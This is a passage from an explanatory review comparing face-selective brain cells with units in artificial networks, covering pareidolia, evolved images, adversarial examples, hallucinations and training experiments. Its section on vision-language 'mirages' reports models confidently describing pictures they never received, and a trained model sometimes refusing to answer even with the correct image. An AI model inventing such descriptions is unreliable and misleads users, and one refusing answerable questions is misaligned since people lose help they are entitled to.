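The label "prefers faces" is still true of these cells, since their d′ for real faces was above 1, but "responds to whatever looks like a face" is false, at least when people judge the resemblance. The results suggest a narrower label, such as "responds to eye-like parts", which also predicts the response to an isolated egg yolk.

But this label is too narrow for real faces. Tong and colleagues had already shown, using pictures of faces with covered eyes, that the human FFA is not just an eye detector. Similarly, in *The neurons that mistook a hat for a face*, Arcaro, Ponce and Livingstone (2020) blacked out the eyes in a photograph and found that cells in the middle face patch of two macaques still responded to the rest of the face, though later than when the eyes were visible.

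Arcaro and colleagues also found responses that involved neither eyes nor a face. Each cell responds to only a small part of the visual field. While a monkey stared at a fixed spot, they showed a large photograph in many different positions, so that a different part of the scene fell there each time. This let them map which parts of the scene excited the cells. As expected, the maps peaked at faces, but they also peaked where an object hid a person's face, and at heads covered by masks, baskets or paper bags.

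To test whether a glimpse of neck or hair explained this, Arcaro and colleagues pasted the same object into a picture twice, once on top of a body and once elsewhere. Cells in the middle patch of both monkeys responded more strongly to the object on the body. With rotated headless bodies, the cells again responded most strongly when their region covered the place where the head should be, so they were not simply responding to a body underneath. Upright bodies still usually produced the strongest responses.

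A body raised the response when the face was missing or unclear, as with an outline or a face-shaped patch of noise, but made no difference when a real face was visible. The response to hidden faces also appeared later. It exceeded the response to the rest of the scene after 119 milliseconds in one monkey and 139 in the other, compared with 92 and 97 for visible faces. Arcaro and colleagues think the cells learned to associate bodies with faces because monkeys usually see the two together.

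An egg yolk and the space above a pair of shoulders have no obvious shape in common, but both are clues to a face. This is a reason to keep the word "face" in the label, since a label that named only one of the clues would fail to predict the response to the other. "Responds to signs of a face" would cover both, as long as the description also listed the signs and how much each one affects the response. It would also leave open whether firing in response to a hat is an error or part of the cell's function.

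### Five networks with different training

Researchers can control what a network learns, which helps them find out why a system might respond to illusory faces. Gupta and Dobs compared five networks of the same design, VGG-16. One was the network that Dobs and colleagues had trained to recognise both people and objects. The other four were trained on the same faces, the same objects or both, but for different tasks. None of the five was trained on illusory faces.

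Gupta and Dobs compared a network with the brain using the 96 pictures from the MEG experiment. For every pair of pictures, they measured how much activity patterns differed in a late layer of the network and how much they differed in the brain at each moment. They then correlated the two sets of differences.

In a separate test, they gave each network a new final stage that classified pictures as "face" or "object". They then covered small areas of each illusory face, one at a time, to see which areas the answer "face" depended on.

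| What the network learned to tell apart | Highest correlation with MEG | Share of the "eye" area that supported the answer "face" |
|---|---|---|
| People, and kinds of object | 0.13 | 0.72 |
| Kinds of object | 0.14 | 0.42 |
| Kinds of object, with all faces as one more kind | 0.13 | 0.52 |
| People | 0.08 | 0.46 |
| People, with all objects as one more category | 0.07 | 0.48 |

The three networks that had learned to classify objects matched the brain best. In their later layers, illusory faces resembled real faces more than the matched objects did. In the other two, this resemblance was weak and faded after the early layers. The network trained on both people and objects did not match the brain better than the network trained only on objects, contrary to Gupta and Dobs's expectation. It was slightly ahead in a finer analysis of only the part of the match that came from illusory faces resembling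 real ones, but this part was tiny in all five networks.

In the "eye" test, by contrast, only the network trained on both tasks depended more on the "eyes" when it answered "face" than when it answered "object". The networks trained on objects but not on telling people apart depended more on the "mouth". Three networks resemble the brain about equally well in how they group the pictures, but only one of them uses the eyes, which earlier work had found to be the most important feature for people. Gupta and Dobs conclude that human-like pareidolia may be a by-product of learning to recognise both individual faces and many kinds of object.

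The test did not show whether that network also depends on the whole layout. Covering the "eyes" can disrupt face detection both in a person who needs to see two eyes above a mouth and in a system that responds only to eye-like parts. Judging by the results of Sharma and colleagues, the network could therefore resemble either human viewers or monkey face cells. Gupta and Dobs also tested only one network for each kind of training, and networks with the same training can differ by chance.

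### How often networks make the error

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Face processing emerges from object-trained convolutional neural networks*, tested whether networks trained only on objects would classify illusory faces as real ones. They took five networks that already recognised 1,000 kinds of object and trained only the last layer of each to separate faces from objects. The networks then classified 13 to 20% of 300 face-like objects as faces, compared with 5 to 7% of ordinary objects.

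The networks made the error more often with face-like objects, but they still classified at least 80% of these as objects. People see faces in such pictures more readily, but the two tasks differed. Zhao and colleagues asked people whether each picture looked like a face, while the networks had to classify each picture as "face" or "object". A person could sensibly say that a socket looks like a face and is an object.

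Gupta and Dobs note that many pictures in ImageNet contain human faces, although Zhao and colleagues describe their original training pictures, which came from that collection, as free of them. Zhao and colleagues also trained new networks on a smaller collection without people, and on a version that also excluded animals. Without animals, the effect shrank to between 2 and 11 percentage points and was no longer statistically significant in two of the five networks. These networks were also poor at the basic task, misclassifying 24 to 41% of ordinary objects as faces.

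The photographs of ordinary objects came from a different collection and were not matched one by one to the photographs of illusory faces. Some of the difference could therefore come from how people photograph objects that look like faces, for instance from close up, rather than from the illusory faces themselves.

### The same answer for different reasons

Chen, Soydaner and Saunders (2026), in *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing*, used stricter controls. They cut face-like regions out of photographs and compared each one with three other images made from the same photograph: a piece of the background, the region cut into 64 tiles and shuffled, and a plain patch of the region's average colour. Each model had to classify every image as a human, animal, cartoon or alien face, or as none of these. The table covers four of the six models and 400 regions in which people had seen a non-human face.

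| Share of "human" answers | Face-like region | Background | Shuffled tiles | Plain colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 59.0% | 12.2% | 25.0% | 0% |
| Qwen2-VL | 51.2% | 51.5% | 59.0% | 100% |
| SmolVLM | 4.8% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0% |
| CLIP (smaller version) | 18.8% | 28.2% | 86.0% | 31.0% |

The controls show that LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL don't share an illusion, although both often answered "human" for the face-like regions. LLaVA-1.5 gave that answer much less often once the face-like arrangement was gone, while Qwen2-VL gave it just as often for pieces of background. SmolVLM came closest to the human judgement, because it rarely called an illusory face human but did so for nearly all real faces. RetinaFace, a program built to find real faces, detected a face in only about 1% of the face-like regions.

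Changing only the wording of the question also changed LLaVA-1.5's answers. When the instructions mentioned that the picture might contain a face-like pattern, and widened "human" to include human-like patterns, it answered "human" for at least 96% of the images of every kind, and its preference for the face-like regions disappeared. These are small models, with at most 7 billion weights, so larger ones may behave differently.

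A shared error is therefore weak evidence that two systems work in the same way. The evidence is stronger if the same changes to the picture remove the error in both. People and macaque face cells differ by this standard, because shuffling the quarters of the picture nearly eliminated the illusion in people, while the cells kept a good part of their preference.

The cells are more like the encoding models that Sharma and colleagues built from an object-trained network. When the researchers gave these models each quarter of the pictures separately, the "eyes" again produced most of the preference for illusory faces. Some agreement was likely because they had fitted the models' weights to reproduce each site's responses. But they had used only ordinary objects for the fitting, so the models could have failed to predict the importance of the "eyes".

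## Synthetic images and hallucinations: responses with nothing there to recognise

A power socket that looks like a face at least has something where the eyes would be. But researchers can make pictures that excite a face cell as strongly as a face does, even though people see no face in them. Some people also see faces when nothing in front of them resembles one.

When a part of a brain or network labelled as recognising faces responds without a face, something else in the input may have triggered it, it may be active without any relevant input, or the label may be wrong. A smoke alarm can go off without a fire in similar ways. Steam from a shower may trigger it, or a faulty circuit may trigger it with nothing in the air. It may also be a working carbon monoxide alarm that the owner has mistaken for a smoke alarm.

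It can be hard to tell whether a part has responded in error or is badly labelled. When steam sets off a smoke alarm, the response is an error if the alarm is labelled a smoke detector, but not if it is labelled a detector of small particles in the air, as an engineer might call it. One way to choose between the labels is to see which better predicts how the alarm responds in new conditions, such as when there is dust or burnt toast.

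### Evolving a picture for one cell

In feature visualisation, a program alters a picture to excite a unit. It calculates how a slight change to each pixel would affect the unit's activity, then brightens the pixels where more brightness would raise the activity and darkens those where more brightness would lower it. It repeats this many times. Training uses the same calculation to adjust the network's weights, but here the weights stay fixed and the picture changes. *Characterization of deep neural network features by decodability from human brain activity* applies this method to units in every layer of its networks.

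This requires every weight between the pixels and the unit, which nobody knows for a monkey's brain. Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, used trial and error instead, guided by the firing of a living cell. Their pictures came from a generator, a network that turns a code of 4,096 numbers into a colour picture. The generator had been trained on more than a million photographs, so its pictures share some regularities with photographs but need not show real objects.

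Each experiment began with 40 random grey textures. A monkey looked at a fixed spot while each picture appeared for a tenth of a second, and the researchers counted the cell's spikes. They kept the codes for the ten pictures that had produced the strongest responses and made 30 new ones by combining earlier codes and changing some of their numbers at random. They repeated this for up to 250 generations, over one to three hours.

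Ponce and colleagues first tried the method on an artificial network, where it often produced pictures that excited a unit more than any of 1.4 million photographs. They then ran 46 experiments in the inferotemporal cortex of six monkeys, and the synthetic pictures became significantly more effective in 45 of them. In 25 experiments, responses to the best synthetic picture and the best natural one differed significantly, and the response to the synthetic picture was stronger in 24 of them.

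The synthetic pictures for one cell that preferred monkey faces showed a tan area with two black dots side by side and a lighter patch below. Another cell's pictures resembled an animal caretaker in a protective mask and gown. Photographs of that person excited the cell slightly more than the synthetic pictures did.

Kanwisher warned that an untested image might produce a stronger response than any tested so far. Evolving pictures is a better way to look for such an image than testing a fixed collection, but it is still far from exhaustive. Even a black-and-white patch of 100 by 100 pixels has about 10^3,010 possible versions, and the method can only find pictures that the generator can make.

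### Whether people see faces in the pictures

Bardon, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features*, asked people what they saw in such pictures. They used 39 pictures evolved for face cells and 47 evolved for cells that preferred objects. The face cells responded at least three times as strongly to faces as to objects, and about as strongly to their evolved pictures as to photographs of faces.

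The generator cannot make realistic photographs, and this alone might make a face hard to recognise. As a control, Bardon and colleagues used it to copy real photographs of faces as closely as possible.

| Picture | Average rating for how face-like it looked (1 to 5) | Share of "yes" answers to "Is there a face in this image?" |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of faces | 4.9 | 94% |
| The generator's copies of faces | 3.1 | 84% |
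| Evolved for face cells | 1.6 | 19% |
| Evolved for cells that preferred objects | 1.4 | 11% |
| Photographs of objects | 1.2 | 5% |

People recognised most of the copies as faces, so the generator's style explains only part of the low ratings. In another test, people chose one of five category names for each picture, so guessing would pick each name 20% of the time. When "face" was among the options, they chose it for 44% of the pictures evolved for face cells and 27% of the other evolved pictures. When people could use any word, their most common description of the pictures evolved for face cells was "monkey", at 14%, while "face" accounted for 4%.

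These results are stronger evidence that the cells don't respond only to faces than the earlier responses to clocks and apples, which were usually weaker than responses to faces. One cell fired 26 spikes a second above its resting rate for human faces and 64 above it for its evolved pictures. If these cells resemble the invented cell with two features, a search can find a combination of features that excites them without finding a face.

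Still, the features these cells respond to are somewhat related to what people call a face. Across 131 natural pictures, ranging from human faces to ordinary objects, a face cell's firing correlated on average at 0.44 with people's ratings of how face-like the pictures were. Sharma and colleagues found almost no such correlation among illusory faces alone. The label "face" therefore predicts these cells' responses fairly well across natural pictures, but poorly for pictures made to excite them.

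Bardon and colleagues conclude that the cells respond to visual features that usually accompany faces, which would make "face" the wrong label. But they acknowledge that they compared monkeys' cells with people's judgements. If monkeys see faces in these pictures, the label may be right. People gave photographs of monkey faces ratings of at least 3, so showing monkeys would not by itself explain the evolved pictures' low scores.

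The label may also fit a whole region better than single cells. A picture tailored to one cell's peculiarities would barely raise a signal averaged over many cells. This might explain why the pictures that Ratan Murty and colleagues synthesised for the human FFA were recognisable faces, but the two experiments also differed in species and method.

Like face cells, most cells in the visual cortex respond to seemingly unrelated things, according to *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* (2026). The paper gives the example of a cell that might respond strongly to a centipede, a truck and a bridge.

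### Meaningless patterns and confident answers

In 2015 Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune used a similar evolutionary search to fool image classifiers, keeping the pictures that most raised a network's confidence in a chosen answer. The search produced abstract patterns and images like television static, which the network classified as objects such as a starfish or a cheetah with more than 99% confidence. The network had to choose from a fixed list of objects, and its training had not penalised confident answers to static.

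*SPOOF* (2025) repeated the experiment on several modern networks and found that all of them made the same kind of confident mistake. A vision transformer, a type of network that became common after 2015, was the most easily fooled. Retraining the networks with fooling images as an extra category only partly solved the problem, since a slightly longer search found new images that fooled them.

*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) takes the opposite approach and alters recognisable photographs without changing the network's answer. The network's score stayed at 100%, but the accuracy of CLIP, which served as a stand-in for human viewers, fell to 33% on altered ImageNet photographs. CLIP's accuracy was 61% after equally strong random noise, and guessing would give 10%. But in a collection of much smaller pictures, CLIP recognised the altered versions more easily than the noisy ones.

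People can sometimes guess how a network will classify a fooling image. Zhou and Firestone took this as a sign that people and networks can use similar features (*Humans can decipher adversarial images*, 2019). But Dujmović and colleagues found that the agreement was weak and fell almost to chance when they controlled the choice of images and answers (*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, 2020). People may have been guessing from superficial clues such as colour. For example, someone who sees only red stitches on white can still guess that a network will label the image a baseball.

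### Different pictures, same activity

A fooling image only has to produce the intended final answer, so activity earlier in the network may still reveal that something is wrong. Model metamers are harder to detect. A metamer is a stimulus that looks identical to a physically different one, as when a mixture of red and green light looks the same as pure yellow light. Similarly, a model metamer is a picture that produces almost the same activity as another picture at a chosen layer of a network.

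In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made each model metamer by recording a layer's activity in response to a photograph, then adjusting random noise until it produced nearly the same activity in that layer. In the networks they tested, later layers receive information about the picture only through that layer, so their activity and the network's answer also matched those for the photograph.

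Feather and colleagues tested ten image networks by asking people to sort the metamers into 16 categories. People could usually recognise metamers from early layers, but their accuracy fell almost to chance for last-layer metamers, many of which looked like noise. The same thing happened with two networks that recognise speech. Changes to the networks' design and training made the metamers easier to recognise, but never as easy as natural pictures or sounds.

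A metamer produces activity in a layer that closely matches the activity produced by a real photograph, so the layer's units stay within their usual range, unlike under strong steering. If researchers had correctly labelled every unit in a late layer using photographs, those labels would still describe an elephant when the network received a metamer of an elephant photograph that looked like noise to a person.

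A metamer made for one network was often unrecognisable to other networks as well. The better other networks recognised a metamer, the better people tended to recognise it. This suggests that some of the differences each network ignores are specific to that network, and that recognising objects does not require ignoring them. Several of the networks were among the best at predicting brain responses, so a network that predicts responses to ordinary pictures well may still respond to unusual ones differently from the brain.

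### Small changes that influence people

Adversarial images are ordinary photographs with small changes that make a network give a wrong answer. People usually miss the changes or dismiss them as noise. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the changes still influence people by showing volunteers two versions of the same photograph. In one experiment, the researchers had altered one version to make networks more likely to answer "sheep" and the other to make "chair" more likely. The photograph showed neither, and volunteers had as long as they liked to choose the more sheep-like version.

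In three experiments of this type, each with almost 400 people, volunteers chose the version the networks favoured about 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. The effect grew as the limit on changes to each pixel rose from 2 to 16 steps on a 255-step brightness scale. In a separate experiment, people who briefly glimpsed images with larger changes made more errors than with control images, though the changes may have hidden useful parts of the picture.

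So people and networks are sensitive to some of the same subtle patterns, but networks are much more sensitive to them. A change that reverses a network's answer only slightly shifts people's choices between two nearly identical pictures, and the volunteers could still see what the photograph showed.

Veerabadran and colleagues also describe an experiment more closely related to face cells. Other researchers trained a network to imitate cells in the monkey face patches, then used it to alter pictures towards a chosen category, such as making a human face more monkey-like. Both people and monkeys responded to the changes as the network predicted, but the changes were large enough for people to see.

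### Faces seen by people with failing sight

In 1758 Charles Lullin, a retired magistrate in Geneva with poor eyesight, began to see well-dressed visitors, pigeons and carriages that were not there. His grandson, the naturalist Charles Bonnet, published an account two years later. People with Charles Bonnet syndrome have visual hallucinations after losing some of their sight, but usually know that what they see is not real. Many see disembodied faces, often with exaggerated eyes or teeth.

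In 1998 Dominic ffytche and colleagues used fMRI to scan people with Charles Bonnet syndrome, who pressed a button when a hallucination began or ended. As ffytche explains in *The Hallucinating Brain* (2013), the active part of the visual cortex matched what each person saw, with activity rising in cortex specialised for colour when someone saw colours and in cortex specialised for faces when someone saw faces. The patients saw too poorly for an ordinary localiser, so the researchers had to locate these areas using published maps of other people's brains. A later team located the areas directly in a person with schizophrenia who had visual hallucinations, and again found a match.

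During these hallucinations, this part of the brain seems to be active without relevant input, and the "face" label predicts what the person sees, which a label based only on the shapes entering the eye would not do. Electrical stimulation of the FFA can also make people see faces, which makes it more plausible that the activity causes the hallucination rather than merely accompanying it.

The usual explanation for hallucinations after sight loss is that the visual cortex becomes overactive when it loses its normal input. In animals, damage to the retina reduces inhibition in parts of the visual cortex, and some cells then fire more on their own. This cannot be the whole explanation, because many people lose their sight without hallucinating. *Visual cortical activity in Charles Bonnet syndrome* notes that researchers are still unsure why they don't.

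In one survey, 46 of 60 patients found no personal meaning in their hallucinations. The hallucinated faces are usually unfamiliar. ffytche therefore thinks they come from general machinery for processing faces, not from stored memories of particular people. This fits the label "face detection" better than "face identification".

*A case of persistent visual hallucinations of faces following LSD abuse* (Iaria, Fox and colleagues, 2010) describes a 49-year-old man whose brain responded differently. Since the age of 21, he had often seen faces when he stared at trees. In the scanner, he saw faces in 31 of 60 pictures of trees. His FFA responded more strongly to real faces than to objects, as usual, but its activity seemed to fall when he hallucinated a face. The average fall across the FFA was not statistically significant (p = 0.18), although a whole-brain analysis showed a significant decrease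 at a spot inside it.

The trees provided some input, so this case is partly like face pareidolia. But their shapes do not explain much, because the man often saw no faces in the scanner when looking at trees in which he had quickly seen them in an earlier test. Several other regions became more active during the hallucinations, including part of the left fusiform gyrus. The man took several psychiatric drugs, and he may have been searching every tree for faces, which could have raised FFA activity even when he found none. The case suggests that a person can see a face without a rise in FFA activity, though one unusual case does not overturn the findings of ffytche and colleagues.

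### A familiar name without an answer

Language models can also answer as though they had information they lack. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes the cause of some of these errors in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead the model to say it cannot answer are active by default. When a question mentions someone the model has information about, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, features labelled "known answer" suppress these default features and the model answers.

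The model normally declined to answer when asked which sport Michael Batkin, whose name was unfamiliar to it, played. When researchers activated the "known answer" features, it answered that he played chess. The model can also give an unfounded answer without any intervention if a name is familiar but it has little other information about the person. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named the one that introduced AlexNet, which Karpathy did not write. "Known answer" features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. These interventions often had to be much stronger than normal activity, so the features probably explain only part of the behaviour.

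If "known answer" is the right label, the features responded wrongly to a familiar name. If "familiar name" is a better label, they responded correctly, and the mistake was to treat familiarity as knowledge. Researchers could test which label fits better by asking the model for a fact it has learned about some obscure people but not about some famous ones. The features should be more active for the famous people if they represent familiar names, and for the obscure people if they represent known answers.

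### Descriptions of pictures that nobody supplied

Vision-language models, which take both pictures and text, often describe pictures that they never received. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mirage* by asking models about pictures in 20 subject areas without supplying the pictures. Leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. When asked to diagnose patients from missing medical images, Gemini 3 Pro reported diseases more often than normal results.

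Asadi and colleagues call this a mirage and distinguish it from ordinary hallucination, in which a model adds false details to a picture it has received. Without the pictures, the models also kept an average of 70 to 80% of their usual accuracy on standard test questions. When the researchers told a model that there was no picture and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell.

A detailed description is not evidence that the visual part of a model is active, so it does not justify comparing a mirage to Charles Bonnet syndrome. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. It outperformed the leading vision-language models and, on average, radiologists, and its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from those written by people. The model had no visual part, so it must have relied on clues in the questions and patterns in the test.

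If a vision-language model does the same, the label "describes the picture" is wrong, and "describes a picture that would fit the question" is better. To find out whether the model also has something like a visual hallucination, researchers would need to check whether features that normally respond to a lung or a face become active without a picture. *Mirage Probes* (2026) found a pattern in models' internal activity that accompanies mirages and separated it into two mechanisms. The pattern could help detect mirages, but it need not come from visual features.

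Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, found mirage rates of 57 to 75% in 14 models on a set of questions, some with blank or unrelated images. They reduced the rate to 7.5% with a separate program that checks whether the image matches the question before releasing an answer. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) trains the model itself to refuse. This eliminated mirages for blank images, but some remained when the model received the wrong image of the right kind, such as a different chest X-ray. The trained model also sometimes refused to answer even with the correct image.

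## Training experiments: why face-selective parts form

Knowing why a part became face-selective helps predict its effect on the network. If training gave a unit its preference for faces because the preference improved the network's performance, the unit probably affects how the network handles faces, including faces that nobody has tested. If the preference arose by accident, there is much less reason to expect that. Similarly, a stone that rolls against a door may hold it open as well as a rubber doorstop does, so "holds the door open" describes both. But the doorstop is more likely to work on a different door, because it was given its shape to hold doors open.

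### Learning to tell pictures apart

Dobs and colleagues trained their network to identify people, so it obviously needed parts that process faces. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, removed that need by training AlexNet on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs without labels, so nothing in the training marked any picture as a face. A program made two distorted versions of each photograph and adjusted the weights so that both produced nearly the same output, while each number in the output carried different information. The network learned to distinguish every picture from the others.

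Prince and colleagues then showed the network 288 grey images each of faces, bodies, scenes, objects and written characters, as well as some scrambled images. They called a unit face-selective only if it responded reliably more to faces than to every other kind of image. They found units selective for faces, bodies, scenes and words, with more of them in later layers. The preferences held for a second set of images, which were in colour and included a wider range of objects.

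To test what the units contributed, the researchers added a final stage that learned to name ImageNet's 1,000 categories. The right category was among the network's five best guesses 61.5% of the time. When they set all the face-selective units to zero, accuracy on the ten worst-affected categories fell by an average of 53.2 percentage points. Removing only the scene-selective units raised accuracy on those ten categories by 2.4 points. They chose the ten categories using one group of images and measured the losses using another, to avoid exaggerating the result. Removing equal numbers of randomly chosen units did not affect particular categories disproportionately.

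ImageNet has no "face" category, but the categories worst affected by removing the face-selective units included several dog breeds and things often photographed with people, such as seat belts and cradles. These losses fit the label "face" fairly well, since a dog's face helps to show its breed. The label "word" fits less well, and "thin lines" may be better, because removing the word-selective units impaired recognition of insects, along with padlocks and dust jackets. Prince and colleagues note that ImageNet contains few words, and suggest that experience with thin-lined things such as insects might prepare a visual system for letters.

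The more strongly a category activated a group of selective units, the more the network's accuracy on that category tended to fall when the group was removed (average correlation −0.57). This is compatible with Lado and Dobs's finding that selectivity was a poor guide to which filters mattered, because they compared filters with one another, whereas Prince and colleagues compared categories for a fixed group of units. So activity can show which categories a group helps with, even if it doesn't show which members help most.

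Prince and colleagues also used the face-selective units alone, with only positive weights, to predict how eight people's FFAs responded to 515 photographs. The predictions correlated with the measured responses at 0.58, compared with 0.32 for a network trained to recognise 3,372 people. The photographs showed varied natural scenes, so this mainly tested how the FFA distinguishes faces from other things. Prince and colleagues accept that predicting its responses to different individuals might require training on faces. Their results therefore give a more convincing explanation of how a part for detecting faces could form than of how a part for identifying people could.

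They present the network as a compromise between the two sides of the dispute over Haxby's decoding results. Each unit's preference depends on what the other units in its layer do, because together they have to distinguish all the pictures. But the final stage could recognise a category from a small share of the units. About 85% of its weights were close to zero, which reduced accuracy by only about one percentage point.

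### Face units before any training

Face-selective units can appear even in an untrained network. Baek, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, gave AlexNet random weights and examined the 43,264 units in its last convolutional layer. On average, about 250 responded reliably more to faces than to other images. Chance alone would have produced no more than about 22 at the threshold they used. By the face selectivity index, these units were about as selective as face cells in monkeys. They also responded more to whole faces than to scrambled ones, and more to upright faces than to inverted ones.

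A unit with random weights still responds more to some combinations of shapes than to others. Drawing the weights of the invented two-feature cell at random thousands of times would produce many cells that happen to prefer faces. Such chance preferences are more common for things with a simple, consistent layout. Baek and colleagues found selective units for 39 of 1,000 kinds of object, including the gazania, a daisy-like flower. In one of their analyses, 465 units preferred faces and 772 preferred horns, but it would be odd to conclude that the network's function was to recognise horns.

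Baek and colleagues report that the face-selective units enable the untrained network to detect faces, but a separate program that they had trained on labelled pictures did the detecting. No later part of the network had learned to use the units' activity. Selectivity alone, even when it is as high as a monkey face cell's, is therefore weak evidence of function.

Prince and colleagues also examined an untrained AlexNet. In one late layer, 14.6% of units were selective for faces, bodies, scenes or words, compared with 35.7% after training. The untrained units' preferences were weaker and did not carry over to the second set of images. The units that Baek and colleagues found did prefer new faces, but the researchers seem to have compared those faces with the original non-face images. Using new objects as well as new faces is a stricter test and an easy way to expose some accidental preferences.

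Baek and colleagues then trained networks on three collections of images. Training on pictures with few faces reduced the units' selectivity and made it harder to detect faces from their activity. Training on ImageNet with an extra set of faces increased selectivity and made faces easier to detect, although fewer units were face-selective than before training. This training seems to have strengthened some of the accidental preferences and removed others. Training on ordinary ImageNet, which includes many faces but has no category for them, also reduced selectivity. Prince and colleagues found stronger selectivity after training on the same images, but they measured it in a different layer and with a different score.

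Lu and Wang (2025), in *Language learning shapes visual category-selectivity in deep neural networks*, took a ResNet-50 that already classified ImageNet photographs and trained it to also produce a numerical description of language about each picture. In one late layer, the share of face-selective units rose from 2.01% to 7.01%, but the units became less selective and were spread more evenly across positions in the picture. Units selective for bodies, places and words showed the same pattern, as did CLIP, which learned from pictures and captions.

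We learn little from a count of face units without also measuring how strongly they prefer faces. Baek and colleagues found that adding faces to the training images produced fewer but more selective units, while Lu and Wang found that adding language produced more units with weaker preferences. Some of the change in the language network may have come from further training rather than from language. Lu and Wang also did not test the network with the extra units removed, so it is unclear whether it needed them.

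Training for one task can also produce units that are useful for another. Liu, Bo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, found filters in an object-trained network that preferred pleasant, neutral or unpleasant photographs. They added a final stage to judge emotion. In the most affected layer, removing the filters for unpleasant pictures lowered this stage's score on one set of photographs from 0.62 to 0.13, while removing random filters had almost no effect. "Emotion filter" describes how the new stage used these filters, but not why they formed. The filters for unpleasant pictures may have learned to recognise objects that often appear in such pictures.

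### Monkeys raised without seeing faces

Researchers can control what a young animal sees, though they cannot retrain its brain from random weights. In *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation* (2017), Arcaro, Schade and colleagues raised three macaques without letting them see faces, except in later tests. Their caretakers wore welders' masks, and a curtain hid the other monkeys in the room. The animals had toys and regular play, and could see hands and bodies. Four other macaques grew up seeing faces.

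By 200 days old, the normally raised monkeys had stable face patches. In the face-deprived monkeys, the preference for faces was weak, inconsistent or absent. They still had patches for hands, bodies and scenes in roughly the usual places, and their hand-preferring area was larger than in the normally raised monkeys (an average of 311 voxels, compared with 202). General damage to the visual system therefore does not explain the missing face patches.

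When Arcaro and colleagues showed the monkeys pictures containing both faces and hands, the normally raised ones looked more at the faces and the others looked more at the hands. The researchers used this difference to explain how face patches could form without an inborn template for faces. At birth, the inferotemporal cortex already contains a rough map of the visual field. A young monkey learns that faces matter and keeps looking straight at them, so the part of the map that represents the centre of gaze becomes tuned to faces.

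Alternatively, monkeys may be born with a face area that withers if they never see a face. Arcaro and colleagues reply that nobody has found such an area at birth, or a genetic marker for one. In monkeys about a month old, the regions that will become face patches respond more to faces than to scenes, but equally to faces and objects. But Arcaro and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment cannot distinguish forming a face patch from maintaining one. *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* adds that the deprived monkeys' face regions never reached normal strength, even after the monkeys began to see faces, perhaps because they had missed a critical period.

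*Face processing in animal models* supports the view that animals are born with a representation of faces. It cites an experiment in which Japanese macaques raised for several months without seeing faces still preferred to look at them. Arcaro and colleagues point out that the deprived macaques' preference for faces over objects was not statistically significant.

Depriving a network of faces has a milder effect. In *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) removed every picture containing a face from AlexNet's training data. A face-selective part still formed, though it was less specific, and the network was not significantly worse at categorising faces or telling them apart. Khosla and Wehbe's models of the FFA also learned to detect faces when trained on scenes without people.

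The difference between monkeys and networks may partly reflect how researchers looked for face-selective parts. Researchers can inspect every unit in a network, but a brain scan shows a face patch only if enough face-selective cells lie close together. The deprived monkeys might have had scattered face-selective cells that the scans missed.

### Faces known by touch

In *Visual experience is not necessary for the development of face-selectivity*, Ratan Murty, Teng and colleagues (2020) scanned people blind from birth as they touched 3D-printed objects. The 15 volunteers felt faces, hands, chairs and mazes on a rotating ring (MIT News, *Face-specific brain area responds to faces even in people born blind*). A region in the usual position of the FFA responded more to the faces than to the other objects, about as strongly as in sighted people who touched the same objects. The sighted people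 might have pictured the faces, which can activate the FFA, but visual memories cannot explain the response in people who have never seen.

Sound can have a similar effect. Plaza, Renier and colleagues (2023), in *Sound-encoded faces activate the left fusiform face area in the early blind*, studied people blind from an early age who had learned to tell simple faces from houses and other shapes using a device that turns pictures into sound. The sounds for faces preferentially activated the left FFA.

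A human face area can therefore form without a person repeatedly looking directly at faces, although gaze may still matter in sighted people. A general preference for curves is also an unlikely explanation, because the blind volunteers' FFA did not respond more to spheres and eggs than to cubes.

Ratan Murty and colleagues found better evidence for the role of connections. They measured how closely activity in the FFA rose and fell with activity in other brain regions. A program trained on this pattern in sighted people could predict where the response to faces would be in blind people, and one trained on blind people could predict it in sighted people. Kanwisher, who led the research, suggests that connections present at birth help determine where the face area forms. But everyone scanned already had a face area, so the scans cannot show that the connections came first.

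The results from blind people and face-deprived monkeys are compatible if a face area needs experience of faces to form, but not necessarily visual experience. The blind volunteers had a lifetime of non-visual contact with faces. The monkeys could presumably feel their own faces, so either that was not enough experience or the two species differ.

The response to touch also supports the label "face" over a purely visual one, such as "two dark spots above a lighter patch". But Ratan Murty and colleagues tested few kinds of object and did not disrupt the region to see whether blind people need it to recognise faces.

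### Why face cells lie together

The networks of Prince and Baek have face units but no face area, because their units have no meaningful positions within a layer. In *A Unifying Framework for Functional Organization* (2024), Margalit, Lee and colleagues placed the units of each convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 on a flat sheet. They trained the network without labels on ImageNet and added a penalty to make neighbouring units respond similarly, as AlKhamissi and colleagues later did with Topo-Omni.

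Suppose a unit that responds to faces lies next to one that responds to chairs. Their activity rarely rises together, so the pair adds to the penalty. The units cannot move during training, but the program can reduce the penalty by changing their weights until they respond to similar pictures. The network must also distinguish pictures, which it could not do if every unit responded alike, so the sheet becomes a patchwork of areas that respond to different kinds of pictures.

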